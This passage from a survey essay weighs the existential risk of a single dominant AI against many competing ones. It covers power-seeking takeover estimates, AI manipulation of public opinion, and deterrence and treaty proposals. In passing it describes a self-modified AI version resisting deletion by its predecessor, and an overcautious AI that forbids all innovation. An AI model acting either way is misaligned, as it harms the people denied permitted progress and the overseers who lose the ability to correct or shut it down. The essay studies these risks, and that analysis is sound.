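or ten billion lives, so the AI would sacrifice everyone. It could protect itself from such reasoning by ignoring very small probabilities, but many small risks can add up. If it ignored every risk below one in 900,000 and then took 100,000 independent risks of one in a million, it would have nearly a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Philosophers have not agreed on a rule that avoids both problems.

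Its *decision theory*, the rule by which it chooses between acts, could be wrong in other ways. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith thinks a bad approach to decision theory could be catastrophic in conflicts and negotiations. For example, an agent that gives in to every threat invites more of them, but one that never gives in may provoke an enemy into carrying out a threat. A singleton has no rivals on Earth, so such mistakes would matter most if it met another civilisation, or if it had made binding commitments before it became dominant.

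Carlsmith considers manipulation a more urgent problem. We want an AI to advise people without manipulating them, but it is often unclear where persuasion becomes manipulation. A very capable AI might know that people will say yes to one wording of a question and no to another. It could not ask them which wording is fair, because their answer would again depend on how it asked. It might end up controlling everybody's opinions while believing it was only explaining things well. Carlsmith thinks systematic manipulation of humanity by AIs would be an existential catastrophe.

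According to *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, an essay on AI safety, a good long-term future seems to require right answers to many hard philosophical questions. Carlsmith partly disagrees. He argues that people get such questions wrong all the time without catastrophe, and that these mistakes are existential only if they lead us permanently down the wrong path. On this view, we don't have to solve ethics before we build advanced AI, as long as we and the AI can still change our minds. In a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher William MacAskill likewise warned that permanently committing to today's best guesses could lock in errors that we can't yet see.

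An AI might also be a better philosopher than we are. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives about 60 per cent odds that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. The blogger thinks that even AIs that failed to do so would probably come closer than humans, but concedes that careful reasoning may only make an AI's beliefs more consistent. In that case, an AI that started from the wrong beliefs would remain wrong. Training could make this worse. *a conflict between ai alignment and philosophical competence*, a forum post, suggests that an AI trained to be sure that its values are right may learn to suppress any reasoning that casts doubt on them.

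Even an AI wiser than people might destroy civilisation by accident. Someone with a terrible theory of ethics usually has little power to act on it, but a dominant AI could impose a somewhat better, still flawed theory on the whole world. Carlsmith's condition, that mistakes remain correctable, therefore matters more than how good the AI's first answers are.

### When the AI or its picture of the world changes

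An AI's goals refer to things in its picture of the world, and that picture may change. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*, because the old goal may have no clear meaning in the new picture. De Blanc imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined. Its new picture may not contain atoms at all, so it has to work out what its goal now requires.

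De Blanc tested a possible solution on a very small problem. An agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four squares, then discovers that there are five. A program looks for the way of translating between the four-square and five-square models, in both directions, that makes their predictions about the agent's movements and observations match as closely as possible. The best result in ten runs matched the ends of the old corridor with the ends of the new one, so the agent still went to the right-hand end. The new middle square counted about equally as the old second and third squares, so if the agent's goal had been to stand on the third square, standing in the middle would have half satisfied it. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for a large model of the world.

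A dominant AI could face the same difficulty with the word "person". Suppose its goal is to keep people alive, and it comes to believe that nobody remains the same person from one day to the next. It might conclude that there is no one to keep alive, or that replacing everyone overnight would make no difference. In an example from Turchin and Denkenberger, an AI that wants people to be happy starts to believe in an afterlife and kills them to send them to paradise, even though its goal hasn't changed.

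People have adapted their concepts to many scientific discoveries. We still talk about tables, for example, even though physicists found that they are mostly empty space. An AI that learned its concepts from human writing would probably adapt them similarly. Carlsmith adds that the unclear cases often matter less. It may be impossible to say whether a self-copying pattern in a computer is alive, but someone who values life need not care much about the answer. But he also suspects that there may be no true answer about whether an old concept still applies after science has changed. If so, even an extremely intelligent AI might not extend the concept of a person as we would.

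An AI might also damage itself when it rewrites its own code. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that every new version may contain new bugs, and the number of possible states grows so quickly with complexity that thorough testing becomes impossible. The AI might lose control of its surroundings while it restarts, or a new version might resist when the old one decides to delete it after a test. Eurisko, an early program that could modify its own rules, had trouble with a rule that tampered with its measure of usefulness. A much more powerful AI with the same fault could lose interest in the world it was supposed to look after.

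A careful AI would have good ways to reduce this risk. It could change one part at a time, try each new version on unimportant work, and keep the old version able to switch the new one off. These precautions take time, and Turchin and Denkenberger expect an AI with rivals to choose a faster, riskier path. A singleton has no rivals, so it could proceed slowly. The old version might still miss a subtle fault in a successor it could not fully understand.

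### If the AI stopped working

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Technicians repaired many of the machines by hand, and most services were back within days. The update affected fewer than one in a hundred Windows computers, and plenty of people still knew how to fix them.

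The failure of a dominant AI could be far worse. Turchin and Denkenberger warn that if it stopped, everything it controlled would stop too, possibly including essential infrastructure, brain implants and defences against other AIs. Some of its machines might instead keep running unsupervised, and military drones could start wars. A breakdown would be more dangerous the more advanced the AI was.

A dominant AI with good goals could destroy civilisation by accident because of a bug, or because it achieved its goal and stopped. An AI whose goal was to look after humanity until the end of the century might switch itself off at the end of 2100. Turchin and Denkenberger also describe "philosophical landmines", ideas that could make an AI halt, get stuck in a loop or become dangerous. For example, it might decide that no observation could justify any goal, conclude that its own goals were arbitrary,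 and stop.

People would be most vulnerable after several generations of dependence on the AI, when perhaps nobody would remember how to run a power station. If cities held two weeks' food and it took two months to get farms and lorries working without the AI, many people would starve even if every machine was undamaged. Sienicki and Sienicki note that widespread reliance on the same system can make many services fail at once, even if none causes the others to fail. Help from elsewhere would then be unlikely, because the rest of the world would be in the same trouble.

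Even so, this accident seems less likely than the others to destroy civilisation permanently. Some people would probably still be able to feed themselves, and the halted AI could not stop them from rebuilding. Turchin and Denkenberger think a late-stage AI is unlikely to halt, and hope that a superhuman AI would design a "safe mode" to recover from most bugs. They think a less centralised AI would resist bugs better, though its parts might be more likely to go to war with one another. An AI that cared about people could also keep them able to manage without it, for instance by switching itself off in one region at a time while local engineers ran everything by hand.

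### Would a wiser agent make these mistakes?

If we can see that a safety argument may be flawed or that a copy may not be conscious, a superintelligence with good goals should see it too. It would try new things on a small scale, prefer steps it could undo, and keep a variety of other minds to check its work. Bentham's Bulldog describes a similar proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman. People would build several superintelligences that reason in different ways, find out which do best on questions with checkable answers, and then put philosophical questions to those. Combining their answers would reduce the damage from any one AI's peculiarities.

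This is a strong reply, and it makes any particular blunder unlikely. But a dominant AI might face a great many decisions that nobody could reverse, such as releasing machines that copy themselves or redesigning the human brain. If each independent decision has a probability *p* of ruining civilisation, the chance of ruin after *n* decisions is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Irreversible decisions | Ruin if each has a 1 in 10,000 risk | Ruin if each has a 1 in 1,000,000 risk |
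|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 10% |

If every wrong decision would ruin civilisation and errors are independent, an AI that is right 9,999 times out of 10,000 is more likely than not to ruin civilisation within 10,000 decisions. The risk would be lower if all the errors had the same cause. For example, if there were a one-in-10,000 chance that the AI's physics was wrong, and its decisions were dangerous only in that case, the risk of ruin would never exceed one in 10,000, however many decisions it made.

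As a dominant AI becomes more powerful, its judgement has to keep up. Suppose the AI runs a 1 per cent risk of ruin in its first decade, and new technology then doubles the number of irreversible decisions it makes in each later decade. If better judgement halves the risk of each decision every decade, the AI still runs a 1 per cent risk per decade. That adds up to about 40 per cent over 500 years, and ruin is almost certain in the end. If better judgement cuts the risk of each decision to a third of its previous level every decade, the total risk never exceeds 3 per cent.

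Power could easily grow faster at first. Luuk gives a schematic formula for an agent's impact on the world, in which intelligence *I*, knowledge *K* and control *C* each run from 0 to 1:

*I* × *K* × *C* + *K* × *C* + *C*.

The highest possible score is 3. An agent with perfect intelligence and complete control, but only a tenth of the knowledge it could use, still scores 1.2, and control alone accounts for most of that. A newly dominant AI might be in roughly this position. It could gain control of the world in a few months, but would then need years of experiments to learn what its new technologies did.

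Over a longer period, there is more reason to expect a singleton to become wise enough to handle its powers safely. It can leave a new power unused until it understands that power. Dangerous inventions may also run out, while knowledge keeps accumulating. Turchin and Denkenberger expect the danger from AI to peak between the first self-improving AI and the moment when one AI or a group of them gains global power, and to decline after that. The AI would still have to judge whether it was ready to use a new power, and that judgement could be flawed, like any other safety argument.

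### Could a dominant AI be too careful?

An AI that took all this seriously might forbid everything new. No argument is certain to be sound, so if it allowed only experiments it could prove safe beyond doubt, it would allow none. People might live in peace and comfort for as long as the Earth could support them, without ever curing the remaining diseases or leaving the solar system. Bostrom would classify this as a crunch, and it would eventually end in extinction. The brightening Sun will probably make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, and an asteroid could kill everyone much sooner if the AI had banned the technology needed to deflect it.

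*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the objection that if tiny probabilities matter, we would have to prohibit almost anything that someone claimed might cause a big enough disaster. It answers that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are far from tiny, but a dominant AI considering a new collider could not give that answer.

Ord and colleagues make a more general argument. Nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, but there is no plausible way it could, and *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two risks cancel out. An AI should compare the danger of acting with the danger of waiting, instead of treating inaction as safe. It could then permit most ordinary inventions while still forbidding a few experiments that could plausibly destroy the world.

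Waiting can be a good choice if it doesn't last for ever. Suppose each year of delay loses a billionth of the resources civilisation could eventually use, which is roughly in line with Greenblatt's estimates. A pause of 10,000 years would then lose one part in 100,000, which would be worthwhile if it removed a one-in-10,000 risk of losing everything. People alive during the pause might disagree, because about 60 million people die every year and a technology the AI was holding back might have saved many of them.

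A long pause might also turn into a permanent one. The AI could always find another test to run, and people who had never known anything else might stop asking for change. To avoid this, the AI could make every ban expire on a set date unless it could show that the danger remained. It could also let people overrule bans on experiments that could do only limited damage. But it would have to decide which experiments those were, and an overcautious AI might classify every experiment as dangerous.

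## Is one dominant AI more dangerous than many competing ones?

One dominant AI is more dangerous than many competing ones if disasters stay local, and less dangerous if they spread to everyone. When one country in a divided world ruins itself, others can intervene or at least survive. But a divided world can also destroy itself by war, or because one careless member releases something that nobody can contain.

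Bostrom's main argument against a singleton, in a 2005 paper that gives both sides, is that if it goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. In a divided world, a failing state loses ground to its competitors, its people can emigrate, foreign inventions eventually reach it, and its reformers can point to better societies abroad. East Germany faced nearly all of these pressures. About three million people left before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who stayed could see on West German television how much better their neighbours lived. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to put it under such pressure. Bostrom suggests that a good one might preserve a variety of societies, but they would exist only as long as it allowed them to.

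Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that it could solve problems that independent powers may be unable to. It could end arms races, which are wasteful even when they do not lead to war. It could prevent a race to colonise space, in which, according to a model by Hanson, competing settlers would use up resources that everyone could have shared. It could also change what evolution rewards, preventing the slow drift that Bostrom called a whimper. And if countries formed a singleton by agreement before anybody had a decisive lead in AI, they could share the benefits more evenly than a conqueror would. But trying to create one by force could start a war with the powers that opposed it.

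### Technologies that a divided world might not survive

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. It was luck that nuclear weapons need materials that are very hard to produce. If anyone could have made a bomb at home, Bostrom thinks that many cities would have been destroyed, and that even in the optimistic case governments would have had to keep everybody under strict surveillance.

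The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when national security is at stake.
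- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A dominant AI could change the first two features by watching everyone and enforcing agreements.

The hypothesis is a weaker argument for a singleton than it may seem, because Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation well below an existential catastrophe. It includes the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. A disaster that killed 1.2 billion people would be the worst in history, but the survivors could probably recover. If global control carried even a small risk of permanent tyranny, somebody who cared mainly about the distant future might prefer to risk the disaster,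 though anyone more concerned with people alive today would probably still choose global control.

Narrower measures might also help. Bostrom mentions limiting access to dangerous equipment, which would give partial protection. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes that researchers map the possible technologies to find the black balls before anyone draws them. He also wants governments to reduce the number of people who would like to destroy civilisation, and he thinks totalitarianism helps create such people. His example is Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth.

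If Ćirković is right, a harsh world government would create some of the enemies it had to guard against. But a novel is thin evidence, and Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that hoped for an apocalypse, arose in a democracy. The effect would matter most under a regime harsh enough to create such enemies but too weak to stop them.

### Ten actors or one?

Suppose that ten powers each run their own AI, and that each AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If a disaster ruins only the power that caused it, and the ten fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is

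0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰.

If any one disaster destroys everyone, the chance of ruin is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

With a single AI in charge of the whole world, the chance is 1 per cent in both cases.

A singleton worsens the dangers that borders would otherwise contain, such as a ruinous economic system, a cruel government or a mistaken theory of what is good for people. It lessens the dangers that cross borders, such as an engineered disease, an experiment that could destroy the planet, or a misaligned AI that escapes from its makers. It also removes the danger of war between great powers, because it has no equal to fight. In a world with ten powers, there are 45 pairs that might fight each other.

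Real AIs could cause disasters of both kinds. In this example, ten powers are safer than one if fewer than about a tenth of the disasters would spread to everyone, and more dangerous if more would. With *n* powers, the threshold is about 1/*n*.

The powers might not fail independently. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance of a hidden flaw that makes all ten AIs fail together, while each AI's total chance of failure remains 1 per cent. In the extreme case, all ten powers use copies of the same AI, and either all of them fail or none do.

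| | Chance that everyone is ruined if disasters stay local | Chance that everyone is ruined if any disaster spreads |
|---|---|---|
| One AI | 1% | 1% |
| Ten independent AIs | 10⁻²⁰ | 9.6% |
| Ten AIs that may share a flaw | 0.1% | 8.7% |
| Ten copies that always fail together | 1% | 1% |

Even a small chance that all ten AIs share a flaw removes most of the protection of having ten, but it hardly reduces the danger from disasters that spread. Shared flaws are plausible, since Cotra expects the AIs running rival armed forces to have had broadly similar training.

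The calculation also assumes that every AI is equally risky, which is probably false. Competition might make developers less careful. If it raised each power's risk to 3 per cent, the chance that at least one caused a disaster would be 26 per cent. But competing powers can also learn from one another's failures, which a singleton cannot do. If the singleton emerged from a race, the world would already have faced the dangers of that race, so a fair comparison would add them to the singleton's 1 per cent.

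### Losing control without a dominant AI

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of their future even if AI never improved in sudden jumps and no AIs conspired to seize power. They think economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because of voting and consumer choice, but probably more because these systems depend on people. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

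In the United States, pay for labour has been about 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. Firms produce what people want because people have money, and people have money mainly because they work. If AI did the work, much of this money would no longer go to workers. Firms that kept humans in charge of decisions would lose business to firms that did not. People would also have less reason to learn skills that AI might soon replace, and without those skills they would be easier to replace.

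States might change in a similar way. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and listen to them. It has less reason to do so if its money comes from oil, and the same might be true if its money came from taxes on AI companies. Culture also depends on people. An ideology that harms its followers too much will run out of them, but AI systems could keep spreading it without human followers.

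Kulveit and colleagues see two problems with taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income. The companies could use their wealth to influence the government and public opinion, and the payments would make citizens dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. At first, people might be richer than ever while their share of influence shrank. Later, AI businesses might outbid them for land and energy until humans could not afford to live. Aligning each AI with its owner would not prevent this, because every AI involved might already be doing what its owner had asked. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop it.

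*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a different slow route. It calls a risk *decisive* if it comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, and *accumulative* if smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event triggers an irreversible collapse. For example, years of manipulation, cyberattacks and mass unemployment might leave institutions so weak that a power failure, which a healthy society would repair in days, caused one system after another to fail.

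Neither route needs a singleton. Kasirzadeh's ends in collapse, whereas the world that Kulveit and colleagues describe might look prosperous for a long time. It is harder to explain why a collapse would be permanent, because survivors could rebuild unless something stopped them. In gradual disempowerment, the AI-run economy and state would still be there to keep people from regaining control.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. They include feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it. Yet people who lost their jobs or influence might organise, strike and vote for restrictions. He adds that people also respond to what they expect to happen. Customers who fear that a bank will fail may withdraw their money and cause it to fail, and fear of advanced AI might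 likewise cause upheaval before the AI exists.

This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but a weaker reason to expect it to end well, because the conflicts could themselves be dangerous. Resistance would also have to come while employers still needed workers, and a country that restricted AI on its own might fall behind its rivals.

### War between AI powers

AI could make war more likely by making the balance of power harder to judge. Rendall and colleagues point out that states can count missiles and planes but not AI capabilities, so both sides might expect to win. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had already weakened it. Automated weapons would leave less time for decisions in a crisis, and a state losing ground might let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system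 is a precedent.

A state that expected its rival to gain a decisive lead might attack first. Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders would readily attack a nuclear-armed rival, especially over a technology that many of them dismiss as science fiction. They think an attack would be more likely if the rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. AI might help to keep the peace, for example by monitoring arms-control agreements.

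A war that humanity could otherwise recover from might still create a singleton by destroying every power able to restrain the winner.

### Would a divided world stay divided?

A multipolar world might be only a stage on the way to a singleton. A lead of a few months could become dominance if progress accelerated enough, and AIs serving rival countries might join forces against those countries. Bostrom adds that a disaster could create support for a singleton, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations, but that wider use of cryptography could make centralised control harder.

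Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that one power becomes permanently dominant. The chance that this has happened reaches 50 per cent after 69 years and 87 per cent after 200. If the yearly chance never falls close to zero, keeping several AIs in competition delays a singleton but does not prevent one. The delay could still be very valuable because it gives researchers more time to solve alignment and governments more time to agree on who should control a dominant AI, although it also leaves more time for gradual disempowerment.

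### Should countries race?

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should try to stay well ahead of China in AI, partly because it could then use some of its lead to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes both that China would not attack first and that American leaders would care enough about safety to use the lead this way. An American monopoly could also help someone become a dictator in the United States.

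Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race: the United States might lose it, it might lead to war, or humanity might lose control of AI altogether. Racing makes the third danger worse because it takes time and money away from safety research and encourages secrecy. One reckless developer can also be enough to cause it. If developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious may decide for everyone, a problem called the "unilateralist's curse". They do not think China is clearly racing towards superintelligence, but warn that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

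Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call an AI race "global Russian roulette" in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of 10 per cent or more, over 30,000 times Compton's limit.

### Deterrence by sabotage

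As an alternative, Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence by the threat of sabotage, which they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They believe the great powers are already in this situation, because large data centres are very hard to protect. The threat would apply both to bids for dominance and to projects that might escape their owners' control.

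Hendrycks and colleagues think the standoff would need maintenance, as nuclear deterrence did. Powers would have to make clear how they would respond to a dangerous project and place large data centres far from cities. They should also allow inspections, so that nobody attacks an ordinary AI service by mistake. AI systems might carry out some of these inspections, since they could report whether a project was following the rules without revealing its secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the standoff to gain time and do not expect it to last for decades.

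In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also oppose a race, but warn that threats of sabotage could escalate into war. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, which they think would be dangerously unstable. Deterrence would also get harder if advanced AI came to need less computing power, because projects would be easier to hide.

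### Could selfish states agree to stop?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests the common assumption that a moratorium must fail because each state would gain by cheating. In its model, two states each choose once, at the same time, whether to race or pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence. A state that pauses keeps control if it wins.

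A safe victory is worth 1. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so it gets nothing if the winner takes everything. Loss of control harms both states by *C*. If the rival pauses, a state should pause too when

*C* ≥ *W* × *q* × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) / 0.15 − 1.

Here *q* is the rival's chance of winning if both pause, and σ measures how unpredictable the race is. If the rival races, the state should still pause when

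*C* ≥ 0.85 × *W* × *q* × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) / 0.15 − 1.

For two equally capable states, *q* is one-half, and the formulas give these thresholds:

| Assumptions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The winner takes everything (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | *C* at least 1.6 | *C* at least 8.9 |
| The loser keeps something (*W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | *C* at least 0.8 | *C* at least 5.9 |
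| The race is less predictable (*W* = 1, σ = 0.2) | *C* at least 0.8 | *C* at least 2.2 |

In the first row, both states race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause. In between, each state does best to copy the other, so the result depends on whether they trust each other. If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to try to overtake it.

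Most people would surely consider human extinction more than nine times as bad as victory is good. The model therefore suggests that states would pause if their leaders really believed the risk was 15 per cent. Roussel and colleagues cite warnings from researchers, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as evidence that concern has grown since 2023. But Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that this concern does not yet determine policy.

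Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that real states can change their minds, that a losing state might keep developing its own AI, and that more than two states could take part. They expect that extra competitors would make a pause harder to sustain. In the model, pausing is also a slower and perfectly safe way to compete, since a state that pauses can still win. In a real moratorium, a state that paused could not win while the moratorium lasted, and cheating might be hard to detect.

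### What would a treaty require?

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a treaty they drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without restraining others, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. Under the treaty, the two countries would therefore lead a coalition that tried to include every country.

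The treaty would ban the training of any AI with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and coalition authorities would have to approve and monitor training that used more than 10²². Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The coalition could punish violations with sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt the offending project.

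Limits on computation would not be enough, because better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of capability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in just over four years, so developers could train it without approval. The treaty would therefore also restrict some AI research. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades.

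Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities it would ban and states could not verify that others had stopped. The draft treaty's inspections and enforcement are meant to address both objections. Like MAIM, the treaty relies on inspection and the threat of disruption, but it would set common rules for when to use that threat.

Scher and colleagues accept that the monitoring could help governments oppress people, but argue that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. They also admit that the political will for a treaty does not yet exist.

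The treaty would not create a singleton, because its members would keep their own armies and could leave. It would tightly control one technology worldwide while leaving most other decisions to separate states. If it worked, countries could still learn from one another's failures, and no single country could impose a failed AI project on everyone. But it would depend on continued agreement between the United States and China.

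Countries could share safety research without waiting for a treaty. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence. For a similar reason, the United States gave the Soviet Union information during the Cold War about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If shared research halved each power's risk in the ten-actor example, the chance of a disaster that destroyed everyone would fall from 9.6 to 4.9 per cent. The powers' AIs might also share the same flaws, but when any one failure is enough to destroy everyone, making each AI less likely to fail matters much more.

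## How likely is such a catastrophe, and how does it compare with other existential risks?

No AI has destroyed a civilisation, so nobody can calculate the risk from past cases. Some researchers break the path to catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each, while others ask many people for a single overall figure. The estimates range from almost zero to more than 99 per cent, but forecasters who compare AI with other threats to humanity's survival usually rank it first.

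Hardly any of these figures are about a singleton. Most cover every kind of AI catastrophe, including a disease that terrorists engineer with an AI's help and the gradual loss of human influence in a world of many AIs. It is often unclear whether they also cover a permanent tyranny run through an obedient AI. The risk from a dominant AI is the chance that one arises multiplied by the chance that it then ruins civilisation. With invented figures of 30 per cent and 25 per cent, the risk would be 7.5 per cent. The published estimates do not give these two chances separately.

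### Six steps to a catastrophe

The best-known step-by-step estimate is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at skills that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion, and that can make plans and understand what they would gain from power. Carlsmith estimates the probability that each of six conditions will hold by 2070, assuming the earlier ones do.

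| Step | Probability, given the steps before | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable price. | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so. | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
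| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered. | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded this to 5 per cent and called it "highly-unstable". In May 2022 he raised it to over 10 per cent. Fairly small changes to the probabilities of the steps can have this effect. If the two steps he put at 40 per cent were each 60 per cent, the total would be nearly 12 per cent, and if they were each 20 per cent, it would be 1.3 per cent. The first step now looks much more likely than 65 per cent, since many forecasters expect such systems within a few years. If it were certain, the other five steps would give a total of about 8 per cent.

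Several readers thought the method made the risk look too small. The Alignment Newsletter called 5 per cent a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the many assumptions in the six claims were false. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit his steps. A reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that a 5 per cent risk means being 95 per cent sure that no such disaster will happen by 2070, and thought this far too confident.

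Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, objects to Carlsmith's framing, which asks what would have to go wrong. One could also ask what would have to go right for humanity to reach a position where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Suppose this takes five successes, each with an 80 per cent chance given the ones before. Humanity would have about a 33 per cent chance of achieving all five, so the risk would be 67 per cent. The same person might find both these numbers and Carlsmith's reasonable.

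The method can also make the risk look too large. People who know little about a step tend to give it a middling probability, and six steps at 50 per cent each multiply to 1.6 per cent. Guesses like these would never produce a total of one in a million, however far-fetched the story. A reader who expects governments to react strongly to a trillion dollars of damage might put Carlsmith's fifth step at 5 per cent, which would reduce his total to 0.6 per cent. But governments would react too late if one system gained a decisive advantage before it did any visible damage. Carlsmith says he focuses less than some other writers on scenarios in which one actor comes to dominate the world.

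### What do AI researchers think?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the largest survey to put numbers on the risk. In late 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences took part, and each received one of three questions. One group estimated how likely advances in AI are to wipe out humanity or disempower it in a "similarly permanent and severe" way, and their median answer was 5 per cent. A second group estimated how likely the same outcome is to result from people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10 per cent. A third group answered the first question with a limit of 100 years, and their median was also 5 per cent.

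Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. Different people answered the two questions, but the groups were large, so the wording most likely affected the answers. People with a firm probability in mind would not be so easily influenced.

The researchers also disagreed widely. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90 per cent of answers to the first question ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. A minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2 per cent.

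Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* gives a reason to doubt that the sample was typical. The organisers invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly six in seven did not take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because he thought many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already feared an apocalypse. Some required participants to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine better than people at every task, which not every researcher believes.

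A team at University College London avoided this problem by asking over 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The team found little concern about extinction, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher who sees a 5 per cent chance of extinction may still worry most about disinformation, which is already a problem.

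People who are skilled at building AI may not be skilled at judging how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many highly skilled AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. ("P(doom)" is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) summarises the same research as identifying two camps, one that views AI as a controllable tool and one that views it as an uncontrollable agent. Learning the main ideas of AI safety may make people more worried, but people who are already worried may also be more likely to learn them.

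Groups that gather because of the subject give much higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience of a discussion at Harvard gave a median answer of around 50 per cent to a similar question before the event. In February 2026, 59 participants in a meeting of AI safety leaders gave a median of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. A reader of *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* objected that it polled people whom the organisers had invited partly for agreeing with a particular set of ideas.

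AI Impacts ran another round of its large survey of researchers in 2024, but its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon". The latest available answers are therefore from 2023, before most of the systems that now worry people. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Someone could hold that view on policy whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent or 50.

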